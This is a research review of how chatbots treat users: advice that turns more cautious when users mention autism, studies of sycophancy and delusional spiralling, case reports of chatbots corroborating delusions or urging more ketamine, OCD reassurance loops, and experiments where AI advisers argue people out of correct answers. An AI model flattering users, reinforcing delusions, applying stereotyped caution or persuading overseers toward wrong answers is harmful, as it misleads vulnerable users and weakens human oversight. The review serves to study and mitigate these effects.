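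The models don't seem to have simply treated autistic users as though they had each stereotypical trait. If they had, autism should have changed the advice most in the same versions of a dilemma where the trait did. But the correlation between the two effects was weak, averaging between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. Wohn and colleagues think the models were also more generally cautious with autistic users. That would fit the table, where the advice moved towards the less risky option in all four dilemmas.

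These effects may be larger or smaller in real conversations. The researchers used invented questions and made the models choose one of two options, whereas a chatbot would normally discuss both and might ask what the person wanted. All six models have also been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently. A change this large in ordinary advice is a good reason to test the newer models.

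### Split reactions

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the changed advice to 11 autistic adults in the US. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out and thought such advice could do real harm, while another thought it made some sense. One appreciated the caution because she didn't want to be pushed into burnout. Another complained that the advice kept people safe but was "not helping you be you". Some participants approved of the caution in one situation and found it patronising in another.

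The change may be reasonable, then. A person who finds noisy bars exhausting may be better off going home, and someone who mentions autism presumably wants it to affect the advice. Several participants also found the answers to autistic users more specific and practical. But the models' only information about these users was the label, which doesn't show whether a particular person enjoys an evening with colleagues or has been lonely for months. Advising someone on the basis of a diagnosis alone is the same kind of mistake as rejecting a job applicant because of one.

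The models' explanations made the pattern harder to object to. Participants who first saw charts of how the advice changed often assumed that its reasoning was condescending. They became more favourable when they read a model's explanation, which might refer to the autistic person's comfort. One admitted jumping to a conclusion "more negative than the reality". But a user can read a considerate answer carefully, find nothing wrong with it and still not know that the same model would usually have encouraged them to go if they hadn't mentioned autism.

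Most participants said they would tell a chatbot about their autism if they wanted advice about relationships with other people. One suggested asking each question twice, with and without mentioning it. A user can do this quickly and alone, but a single comparison can easily mislead because a model's answers to the same question vary. At its average rates, Claude 3.5 Haiku would tell a user to decline when autism is mentioned and to go when it isn't in only about 63% of comparisons ($0.744 \times 0.845 \approx 0.63$). To detect smaller changes, the user would have to ask many times.

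Others preferred to describe relevant traits instead of giving a diagnosis. This gives the chatbot better information, but it doesn't always prevent stereotyped advice. Claiming a stereotypical trait rather than its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations. For example, someone who hopes to learn how to comfort a grieving friend, and says they have poor social skills, might be told to leave the friend to a therapist.

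Chatbots may also still give unsuitable advice after a user mentions autism. Only two of the workers in Jang and colleagues' study told GPT-4 they were autistic. It still recommended things like eye contact and smiling, though less than before, and in one conversation it suggested telling the employer about the diagnosis, which can be risky. A user who discloses a diagnosis could therefore get more cautious advice about going out but still get neurotypical advice on how to behave at work.

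### What tests with typical users miss

Testing a more varied group can show a company that people respond differently to the same alarm or explanation, but it isn't enough when the system itself responds differently to different users. Suppose a company's chatbot behaves like Claude 3.5 Haiku, advising users to decline an invitation in 15.5% of cases when they don't mention autism and 74.4% when they say they are autistic. If 2% of testers mentioned being autistic, the overall rate would be $0.98 \times 15.5 + 0.02 \times 74.4 \approx 16.7\%$, and the company would be unlikely to notice the increase. Recruiting more autistic testers wouldn't help if they didn't tell the chatbot they were autistic, and those who did would see only their own answers.

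Telling a chatbot about an autism diagnosis can also change how many bad answers a person gets. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ella and Finn each accept 60% of the bad advice they get from a chatbot. Ella hasn't mentioned a diagnosis and gets 5 bad answers in every 100, while Finn has mentioned one and gets 15. Ella then accepts three bad answers and Finn accepts nine. An experiment that gave them the same planted errors would correctly find no difference in how they rely on AI, but it would not show that Finn comes to more harm because he gets more bad answers. A chatbot that used Finn's diagnosis well could instead give him fewer bad answers than Ella.

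Companies can look for such changes cheaply by sending a chatbot thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user mentions a diagnosis. The test requires no volunteers, so they could repeat it with every new model. Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder, because autistic people disagree about them. A chatbot could avoid some of the problem by asking whether the user would rather save energy or try something difficult. Wohn and colleagues suggest a setting that users could adjust, though they point out that people who need advice may not know which kind they need.

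A chatbot's memory makes the effect harder for users to notice. In the experiment, the user mentioned autism in the same message as the question, but some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations. A person who mentioned a diagnosis in March might get more cautious advice about a promotion in June without connecting the two. One participant said she might mention autism in one of ChatGPT's temporary chats because she didn't want the disclosure to affect later answers. An employee using a company's chatbot may not have that option. If the software stores the employee's accommodation requests, it could change its advice in ways that neither the employee nor the employer would think to check.

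## Flattering chatbots and the users most at risk

Chatbots adapt to a user's opinions as well as to a diagnosis. When someone describes a quarrel and asks who was to blame, a chatbot will often say that they did nothing wrong. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. It matters for oversight because many people use a chatbot to check their own judgement, and one that always agrees won't alert them to their mistakes.

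Experiments show that chatbot flattery sways ordinary people, and the personal traits researchers have measured make little difference to how much. But the experiments included too few people with any rare condition to show whether flattery affects them more. Psychiatrists have reported serious harm to chatbot users prone to delusions or mania, though nobody knows how often the chatbot caused it.

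### Quarrels, real and invented

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how much 11 language models flatter people. They took 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing only posts where the top reply said yes. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

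The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit. For example, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read an AI's reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

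The table shows how much the flattering AI raised or lowered average ratings compared with the critical one, on scales of about seven points. Willingness to repair combines three questions, about apologising, making things better and changing something about oneself.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
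| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

Flattery changed people's judgement at most about half as much when the quarrel was their own, perhaps because they had information about it that the AI lacked. Flattery still made them trust the AI more, so their trust was a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

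When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, they added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. It swayed them more if they considered the adviser objective.

These figures compare a flattering AI with one that treated the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some of the effect may come from the critical AI making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A later experiment with 1,099 people did include a neutral AI. In that experiment, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be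 true, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right, but the later one is a reason to doubt that a single flattering chat does as much harm as the table suggests.

### The claim that anyone is susceptible

Cheng and colleagues found that personal traits barely changed the effects of flattery, and concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people. They softened this to "almost anyone" in *Science*.

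The researchers measured participants' age, gender, ethnicity, attitude to AI, how many AI models they had heard of or used, how often they used them, and five broad personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). The personality test had only ten questions, two per trait, so it was a rough measure. The researchers did not report asking about diagnoses, delusional ideas, loneliness or need for cognition.

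Part of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the live experiment, adjusting for all these traits changed flattery's effect on how much participants felt in the right from 1.03 to 1.06 points. The researchers had assigned people to the two AIs at random, so both groups had a similar mix of traits. Adjusting for those traits would therefore have changed the effect little even if flattery had worked on only half of the participants.

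A better test is whether flattery had a larger effect on people with more of a trait. After correcting for the number of tests, Cheng and colleagues found one such case. In the imagined quarrels, the more people liked AI, the more flattery strengthened their belief that they were in the right. They dismissed this result because it was not significant in the live experiment.

Liking AI may well strengthen the effect of flattery, a possibility that may have been dismissed too quickly. For each extra point on the attitude scale, flattery reduced willingness to repair by a further 0.21 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.20 points in the real ones. Neither result was significant after the correction, but chance is much less likely to produce nearly the same figure in two separate samples than to produce it in just one.

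### Why rare groups disappear

Suppose the researchers had asked about a condition that 5% of people have. Of the 800 people in the live experiment, 40 would have had it, about 20 with each AI. The uncertainty about flattery's effect on those 40 depends on how much individual ratings vary. The published interval for the average effect on feeling in the right runs from 0.81 to 1.26, or about 0.225 either side of the middle. With 400 people per AI, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.6:

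$$\frac{0.225}{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{400}}} \approx 1.6$$

For two groups of 20, the 95% margin is therefore

$$1.96 \times 1.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 1.0$$

This is as large as the average effect. If flattery affected people with the condition as much as everyone else, the experiment could easily have shown no effect on them or twice the usual effect. The difference between the two groups would have to be about 1.5 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

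As in the invented trial of an interface, the overall average could hide even a difference that large.

The same uncertainty affects the results for non-binary participants, a group the researchers did record. The imagined quarrels included ten of them among 804 people, and flattery seemed to reduce their willingness to repair the relationship by 2.6 points more than other people's. After correction, this large difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0505, against a cut-off of 0.05). The live experiment also had ten non-binary participants and found no significant difference. The first result was probably a fluke, but it is hard to be sure with only ten people.

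The live experiment may also have excluded some of the people most at risk. To take part, people had to remember a quarrel very similar to one of four examples, all about friends, partners or family. The researchers turned away 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited. Very isolated people were probably less likely to qualify, since they have fewer people to quarrel with.

Recruiting by diagnosis would let researchers make the comparison with far fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, they would need about 6,800 people from the general population if 5% had the condition, but about 1,300 if they recruited so that half had it.

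### Three weeks of flattery

Habitual use may matter more than a single chat. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people in the US for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering AI, a neutral one or one that challenged their views, while others used no AI.

People with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They spent about as much time with other people, so the AI didn't seem to make them withdraw. Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering AI raised the standard they judged their friends by. People felt better understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering AI, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one.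 Among people with the flattering AI, the preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of the AI also shrank.

These effects are small, and three weeks is short. But the AI kept no memory between conversations, and one that did might make users feel even better understood. When 500 other people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

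Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can protect people from flattery by disagreeing with them. Some people don't have that protection, including the autistic workers who had nobody to ask about communication at work. Autistic users who want validation may also find a flattering chatbot especially hard to give up. The researchers haven't reported whether lonelier participants were affected more. With about 340 people in each group, they would face the same difficulty with rare conditions as Cheng and colleagues.

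### How flattery can mislead a perfect reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only careless thinkers fall for flattery. Their paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, uses a mathematical model of someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

In the model, vaccines are safe, but this person, here called Grace, is unsure whether they are. In each round, she states an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are safe, she says they are safe 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. It tells her one of them, and she updates her belief.

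An impartial chatbot picks one of two facts at random. A flattering one picks a fact that supports what Grace has just said, and invents one if neither does. Grace assumes the chatbot is impartial.

Each message in favour of the falsehood multiplies its odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Starting from even odds, Grace becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received 12 more messages for it than against it, since $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. With an impartial chatbot, most messages support the truth, so the chance of this ever happening is $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, or about 0.8%.

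Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. When the chatbot flattered the user in every reply, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when it flattered them in only 10% of replies, significantly more users became that sure than with an impartial chatbot. If Grace voices a doubt early on, the flattering chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again, even though the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything.

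Banning invented facts helps, but not enough. Suppose Grace is already almost certain of the falsehood and the chatbot can only tell her true facts. The chance that at least one of the two facts supports her is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$, so a chatbot that always flatters her will strengthen her belief more often than it weakens it. If it flatters her in a share $\pi$ of its replies and is otherwise impartial, this remains true as long as

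$$0.64\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) > 0.5$$

which means that $\pi$ has to be above about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

Warning users doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another version of the model, Grace knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how much from its replies. She is misled much less often, but a chatbot that flatters her in 10% to 50% of its replies still misleads her more often than an impartial one. Heavier flattery is easier for her to notice. A chatbot that flatters her using only true facts misleads her more than one that makes things up, probably because selective truth is harder to spot. This is a problem for the EU's approach to automation bias, which relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias.

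Real people react to flattery in more varied ways than Grace. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. A warning might therefore protect only some users.

In the model, Grace gets all her evidence from the chatbot, whereas most people can ask a friend or look something up. The model therefore better describes someone who spends every evening alone with a chatbot than someone who consults one occasionally.

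The model shows that people can be misled without reasoning badly, but two people who reason equally well can face very different risks because of what they already believe. If Grace starts out 80% sure of the falsehood, she becomes 99% sure after receiving eight more messages for it than against it. If she starts out 20% sure, it takes 15 more for than against.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled delusional conversations and found that the strongest influence sustaining them was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements. If that is right, a chatbot that stopped flattering users could still build on its earlier mistakes. Starting a new conversation might help, unless the chatbot remembers the old one.

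### Delusions and mania

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence, are a common symptom. People in a manic episode have unusual energy, sleep little and often have grandiose ideas. A chatbot that praises every idea is a danger to someone in either state.

Psychiatrists have begun to look for such harm in medical records. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers searched the records of psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "ChatGPT". Fortune (2026) reports that the records covered nearly 54,000 patients, and Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. The researchers found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have got worse because of a chatbot, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Long and intensive use seemed particularly harmful,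 especially for people prone to delusions or mania.

Chatbots may harm more than 38 in 54,000 patients, because staff don't always ask about chatbot use and patients with delusions may hide their chatbot conversations. But some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group.

In much larger-scale data from 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean at least 630,000 people with such signs if the share hasn't changed. These people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so the figure measures how many users might be at risk, not how many the chatbot harmed. The experiments on quarrels can tell us little about this group, because a random sample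 of 800 weekly users would contain, on average, about 0.6 people with such signs.

Individual cases show how a chatbot can make an illness harder to treat. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Over six weeks of treatment, he improved little, became more secretive, and began to spend most evenings alone with an AI. His delusions came first, so the chatbot can't have started them. His heavy use might have been a symptom of the illness as well as an obstacle to recovery.

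Other people seem to have had no such illness beforehand. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued, as Grace's might even after she is warned. A support group, the Human Line Project, has collected almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

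These cases support the claim that people without a diagnosis can be susceptible, but they don't show that everyone is. Some people have vulnerabilities that no doctor has recorded, and ketamine can itself cause psychotic symptoms. Mild delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that whether they are a clinical problem depends on how strongly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot could therefore push someone from a harmless odd belief into illness, and a study that only compared people with and without a diagnosis would miss this.

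*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false claims. Vulnerability would then be a moderator, which the experiments were too small to test.

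A person with mania could also be in more danger without being any easier to persuade. Suppose a chatbot makes two people equally confident in a business idea. One tells a friend about it and goes to bed, while the other, in a manic episode, stays up all night and spends their savings. A questionnaire about confidence would show the same effect on both. So flattery could sway almost anyone while a few people suffer most of the serious harm.

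### Reassurance and obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurring unwanted thoughts, such as a fear of having hurt someone, and feel compelled to repeat actions, such as checking. *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking* puts the share of people who ever have OCD at 3.5%. At that rate, the live experiment on quarrels would have had about 14 such people with each AI, and a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

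Many people with OCD ask others for reassurance, including nearly half of those in a study cited by *Untouched*, a review of OCD and touch. One possible reason is a lack of confidence in their own judgement, which *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* describes as more common among people with OCD.

Reassurance brings relief, which teaches the person to ask again when the doubt returns. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that chatbots can keep this cycle going because they will answer the same question as often as someone asks. A friend would eventually get tired or refuse. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who worry excessively about flaws in their appearance, can upload photo after photo for a chatbot to judge. The argument applies less to compulsive hair-pulling, where the relief comes mostly from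 the action itself.

A chatbot can cause this harm even when its answers are correct. Suppose Hugo asks 30 times in one evening whether he could have caught a disease from a door handle, and the chatbot correctly says each time that it's very unlikely. He has reinforced a compulsion, but because he accepted no wrong answers, his over-reliance rate is zero. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would rate him an excellent overseer and miss the harm.

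The standard advice to check what a chatbot says could make things worse for Hugo. A reminder to verify important information might help a person who trusts the chatbot too much, but someone who already checks compulsively could take it as another reason to doubt. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The direct evidence is thin, and much of it concerns older technology. In *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, people with OCD told interviewers that search engines, social media and health portals encouraged their checking. One person spent hours every day researching health after seeing a video about a food and liver disease. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports a similar complaint about ChatGPT from Reddit. A user with anxiety, who didn't mention having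 OCD, wrote that when they asked for data about illnesses, which makes their anxiety spiral, ChatGPT provided it and offered more.

### Less flattery, or flattery for those who want it

The simplest remedy is to make chatbots less sycophantic for everyone, because that requires no diagnosis. Noshin and colleagues think removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, because people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often look for affirmation and say it helps them. Their evidence is what people wrote on Reddit, which is a better guide to what users value than to what is good for them. In the three-week experiment, people felt better after talking to the flattering AI, but they didn't feel better understood by other people or become more open to being wrong.

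A chatbot could still provide much of the comfort without agreeing with the user. It can acknowledge that someone is frightened without confirming that the neighbours are spying on them. For someone with OCD, though, the comfort itself may be the problem, and a chatbot might help more by pointing out that they have asked the same question several times. A single rule about warmth is therefore unlikely to suit both an isolated person who needs encouragement and someone who keeps seeking reassurance.

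Another option is to involve someone the user trusts. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact. This might restore some of the protection that friends provide, but only for users who have someone to name and choose that person while they are well. The 19-year-old who hid his online life from his parents might not have named them as his contact.

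Researchers could recruit people with and without a history of psychosis who already use chatbots, and randomly give half of each group a less flattering version. This would avoid giving people with that history a chatbot designed to agree with their delusions, which would be unethical. If the change helped people with that history more, it would be the first experimental evidence that flattery had been harming them more. The experiment would probably need more than 1,300 people, because two ordinary chatbots would differ less than flattery and condemnation do. It would also have to measure sleep, symptoms and time spent alone, because someone who is getting ill can still answer questions about being in the right the same way as everyone else.

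## Persuasion by an AI assistant that is wrong

An AI can mislead people by arguing them out of a correct answer, as well as by agreeing with them. An overseer who asks the AI about a suspected error may get a fluent defence of it. In experiments, students' chance of giving in to a wrong argument depended heavily on whether they had found out how accurate the AI's earlier advice was, and much less on the personal traits the researchers measured. The researchers didn't record whether any of the students were neurodivergent, so the closest evidence on neurodivergent people comes from research on police interviews, in which the persuader is human.

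### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar was half full on day 9, though day 5 is the tempting answer. Participants rated their confidence in each answer. The students got about half the questions right.

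Most participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, usually an OpenAI language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

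| Experiment | Correct answer shown after each conversation | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
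| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned which students got feedback. For the last conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched went from a right answer to a wrong one. Among students who got feedback, 67% switched when the adviser had always been right before, and 21% switched when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

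In the first two experiments, the students were very unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance alone, so the high persuasion rates are less alarming than they look. But the students couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded them 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, so their sensitivity to the difference was about zero.

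About half the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the persuasion therefore came from the argument rather than from any tendency to defer to a machine.

Arguing back sometimes helped. When GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, stopped defending its answer, hardly anyone switched. But it rarely did so, and GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never did in 702 conversations. By then the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 stopped defending its answer most often, but that explains only part of the change.

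### Why feedback matters so much

Without feedback, the students had almost no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one. For each student's first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong. An adviser that was always right agreed with the student's two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones. An adviser that was always wrong did the reverse, so either way the student saw two agreements and two disagreements.

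If a person is right about a share $k$ of questions, an adviser that is always right disagrees with them $1-k$ of the time, and one that is always wrong disagrees $k$ of the time. At $k = 0.5$ both disagree equally often, but at $k = 0.9$ the first disagrees 10% of the time and the second 90%. An overseer who knows the field well could therefore recognise a terrible adviser without any feedback, as long as they trusted their own knowledge. But most people consult an AI about things they don't know, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were still wrong 45% of the time.

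The students did notice some errors. In the third experiment, among students who had conversations without feedback, false arguments in the first four conversations succeeded 48% of the time and true ones 81%. But resisting a false argument didn't make students warier of the same adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, students rated the adviser that was always right as wrong less often than the other two, yet they followed all three equally.

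Feedback has a serious drawback, however, because people learn from it about the adviser and not about the question. In the third experiment, feedback cut the success of the adviser that had always been wrong from 48% to 21%, but raised the success of the one that had always been right from 38% to 67%. The average of the two hardly changed, from 43% to 44%. Overseers of a good AI system face the second kind of adviser, since they have watched it succeed many times before it fails. Feedback would also make them readier to accept its correct answers, a benefit that couldn't appear in the last conversation of this experiment.

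An employer who plants errors in an overseer's queue could reveal each one straight afterwards, which would give the overseer feedback and stop the AI's record from looking perfect. The fourth experiment offers some support for this. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. But a record of being right only half the time would also make people reject good advice, so the employer would have to keep planted errors fairly rare or tell overseers which ones were planted.

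People also seem to trust an AI before it has proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the AI persuaded the participant in 83% of the first conversations in which they disagreed. Human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer, succeeded in 50%. A perfect record raised the AI's success rate only a little, so feedback mainly reduced trust.

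Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was wrong. Students whose adviser had been wrong in all four early conversations thought it about as likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). An overseer who can't tell these apart may keep correcting individual outputs when they should ask someone to suspend the system.

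### Who resisted

In the first three experiments, students also completed a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. It covers ten traits, including self-control, thinking ahead and liking advertisements. Students who scored one standard deviation higher overall gave in about 3.9 percentage points more often.

Most of this came from need for cognition. Each standard deviation increase in it lowered the adviser's success by 3.9 points. After correction for testing ten traits, need for cognition was still significantly linked to how far students' confidence moved, but its link to whether they switched narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Low self-control and a failure to think ahead, which resemble some symptoms of ADHD, had no link that remained significant after the correction.

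The result for need for cognition conflicts with the meal experiment, in which people who enjoyed thinking followed wrong advice more often. This may be because people in the meal experiment could avoid bad advice by ignoring the AI, whereas these students had to deal with an argument against their own answer.

Students who reported more training in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident, but no harder to persuade. This is weak evidence about real experts, because only 3% of the ratings were at the most advanced level. Experienced radiologists, for instance, resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than beginners did.

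Feedback mattered far more than these traits. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was 27 points less successful. For personality to make the same difference, two people would have to be about seven standard deviations apart in susceptibility, which almost never happens. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers could switch feedback fully on or off, but a short questionnaire measures a trait only roughly.

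A small average slope can also hide a large effect in a rare group, and it does not show whether feedback works equally well for everyone. Learning from feedback requires remembering how earlier conversations turned out, so people with poor working memory might benefit less, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Jones and colleagues asked participants for their year of birth, gender and native language, but not about any diagnosis. Asking wouldn't have helped much, because only 97 students in the third experiment had conversations without feedback, too few to study a rare condition. They also excluded 48 of that experiment's 486 participants for failing an easy attention check or answering too fast. This is normal practice, but it may have excluded people with attention difficulties at a higher rate than others.

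The students all attended one American university and received no reward for correct answers. They might have argued more if the task had involved a patient's scan instead of a jar of sourdough.

### Training people to resist

Feedback isn't always available, so Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried preparing people in advance. In their tutorial of about 15 minutes, users act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply a reward system would prefer. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

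Each of the 274 participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped the participant choose a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands.

The tutorial lowered the odds of giving in by 42%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Trained people also gave in less often to the charity's chatbot, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build resistance to honest persuasion as well as to manipulation. An overseer with that resistance would reject more of the AI's good outputs as well as more of its bad ones.

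Trained participants rated their own AI literacy higher than control participants rated theirs (55.2 compared with 51.4 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Together with the finding on self-rated expertise, this suggests that employers can't identify who will resist an AI's wrong answer by asking people how much they know. A company that used self-ratings to show it was developing AI literacy under the AI Act might learn very little about whether its staff can resist a wrong answer.

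Fan and colleagues adjusted their results for education and experience with AI and persuasion, but not for attention, reading or any diagnosis. The tutorial might work less well for people who struggle to read or concentrate for 15 minutes, or its game-like format might suit some of them better than a video.

### Can evidence about human persuaders fill the gap?

Researchers have mostly compared ways of persuading rather than kinds of people being persuaded. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the two were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), but results varied considerably between studies.

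Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic, or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained why results varied between studies. None of these made a significant difference by itself. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but with only 12 results, the analysis may have fitted noise. It did not include the traits of the people receiving the messages.

Even if AI and human persuaders are equally persuasive on average, they may sway different people. Some people may find it easy to contradict a machine but very hard to contradict a police officer. Evidence about how neurodivergent people respond to human questioners is therefore only a rough guide to how they would respond to an AI.

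### Suggestibility and compliance

Psychologists who study police interviews distinguish suggestibility from compliance. Maras and Bowler (2012), in *Suggestibility, compliance and psychological traits in high-functioning adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, define suggestibility as personally accepting suggested information, and compliance as going along with it despite private disagreement. A suggestible overseer would come to believe the AI's mistake, whereas a compliant one might approve an output they thought was wrong.

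In the standard test of suggestibility, an examiner reads a short story aloud and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. One question is whether a couple had a dog or a cat, although the story mentions neither. The examiner then tells the person that they made errors, however well they did, and repeats the questions to see which answers change. A chatbot that insists a user is mistaken applies similar pressure. The usual measure of compliance is a questionnaire with statements such as "I give in easily when I am pressured".

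Maras and Bowler gave these tests to 62 autistic and non-autistic adults, although not everyone completed both. They found no significant difference in suggestibility or compliance, even though the autistic group was more anxious in general and more paranoid. An earlier study by North and colleagues also found no difference in suggestibility, but its 26 autistic adults reported more compliance than the comparison group. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

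An earlier experiment by Maras and Bowler more closely resembles chatbot use, because the false information came in writing. Participants saw slides of a bank robbery and then read a mock newspaper report that contained errors. Autistic and non-autistic people later repeated these errors to a similar extent, and both groups were more likely to repeat an error if it fitted a typical robbery. If this carries over to AI, both groups will be more likely to repeat an assistant's mistakes when those mistakes are plausible.

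*Compliance in autism* (Chandler, Russell and Maras, 2019) compared 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults on a self-report questionnaire and on their responses to "door-in-the-face" requests, a large request followed by a smaller one. The autistic adults were more compliant on both measures. However, questionnaire scores didn't predict who complied with the requests, so an employer couldn't use the questionnaire to identify overseers who would give in.

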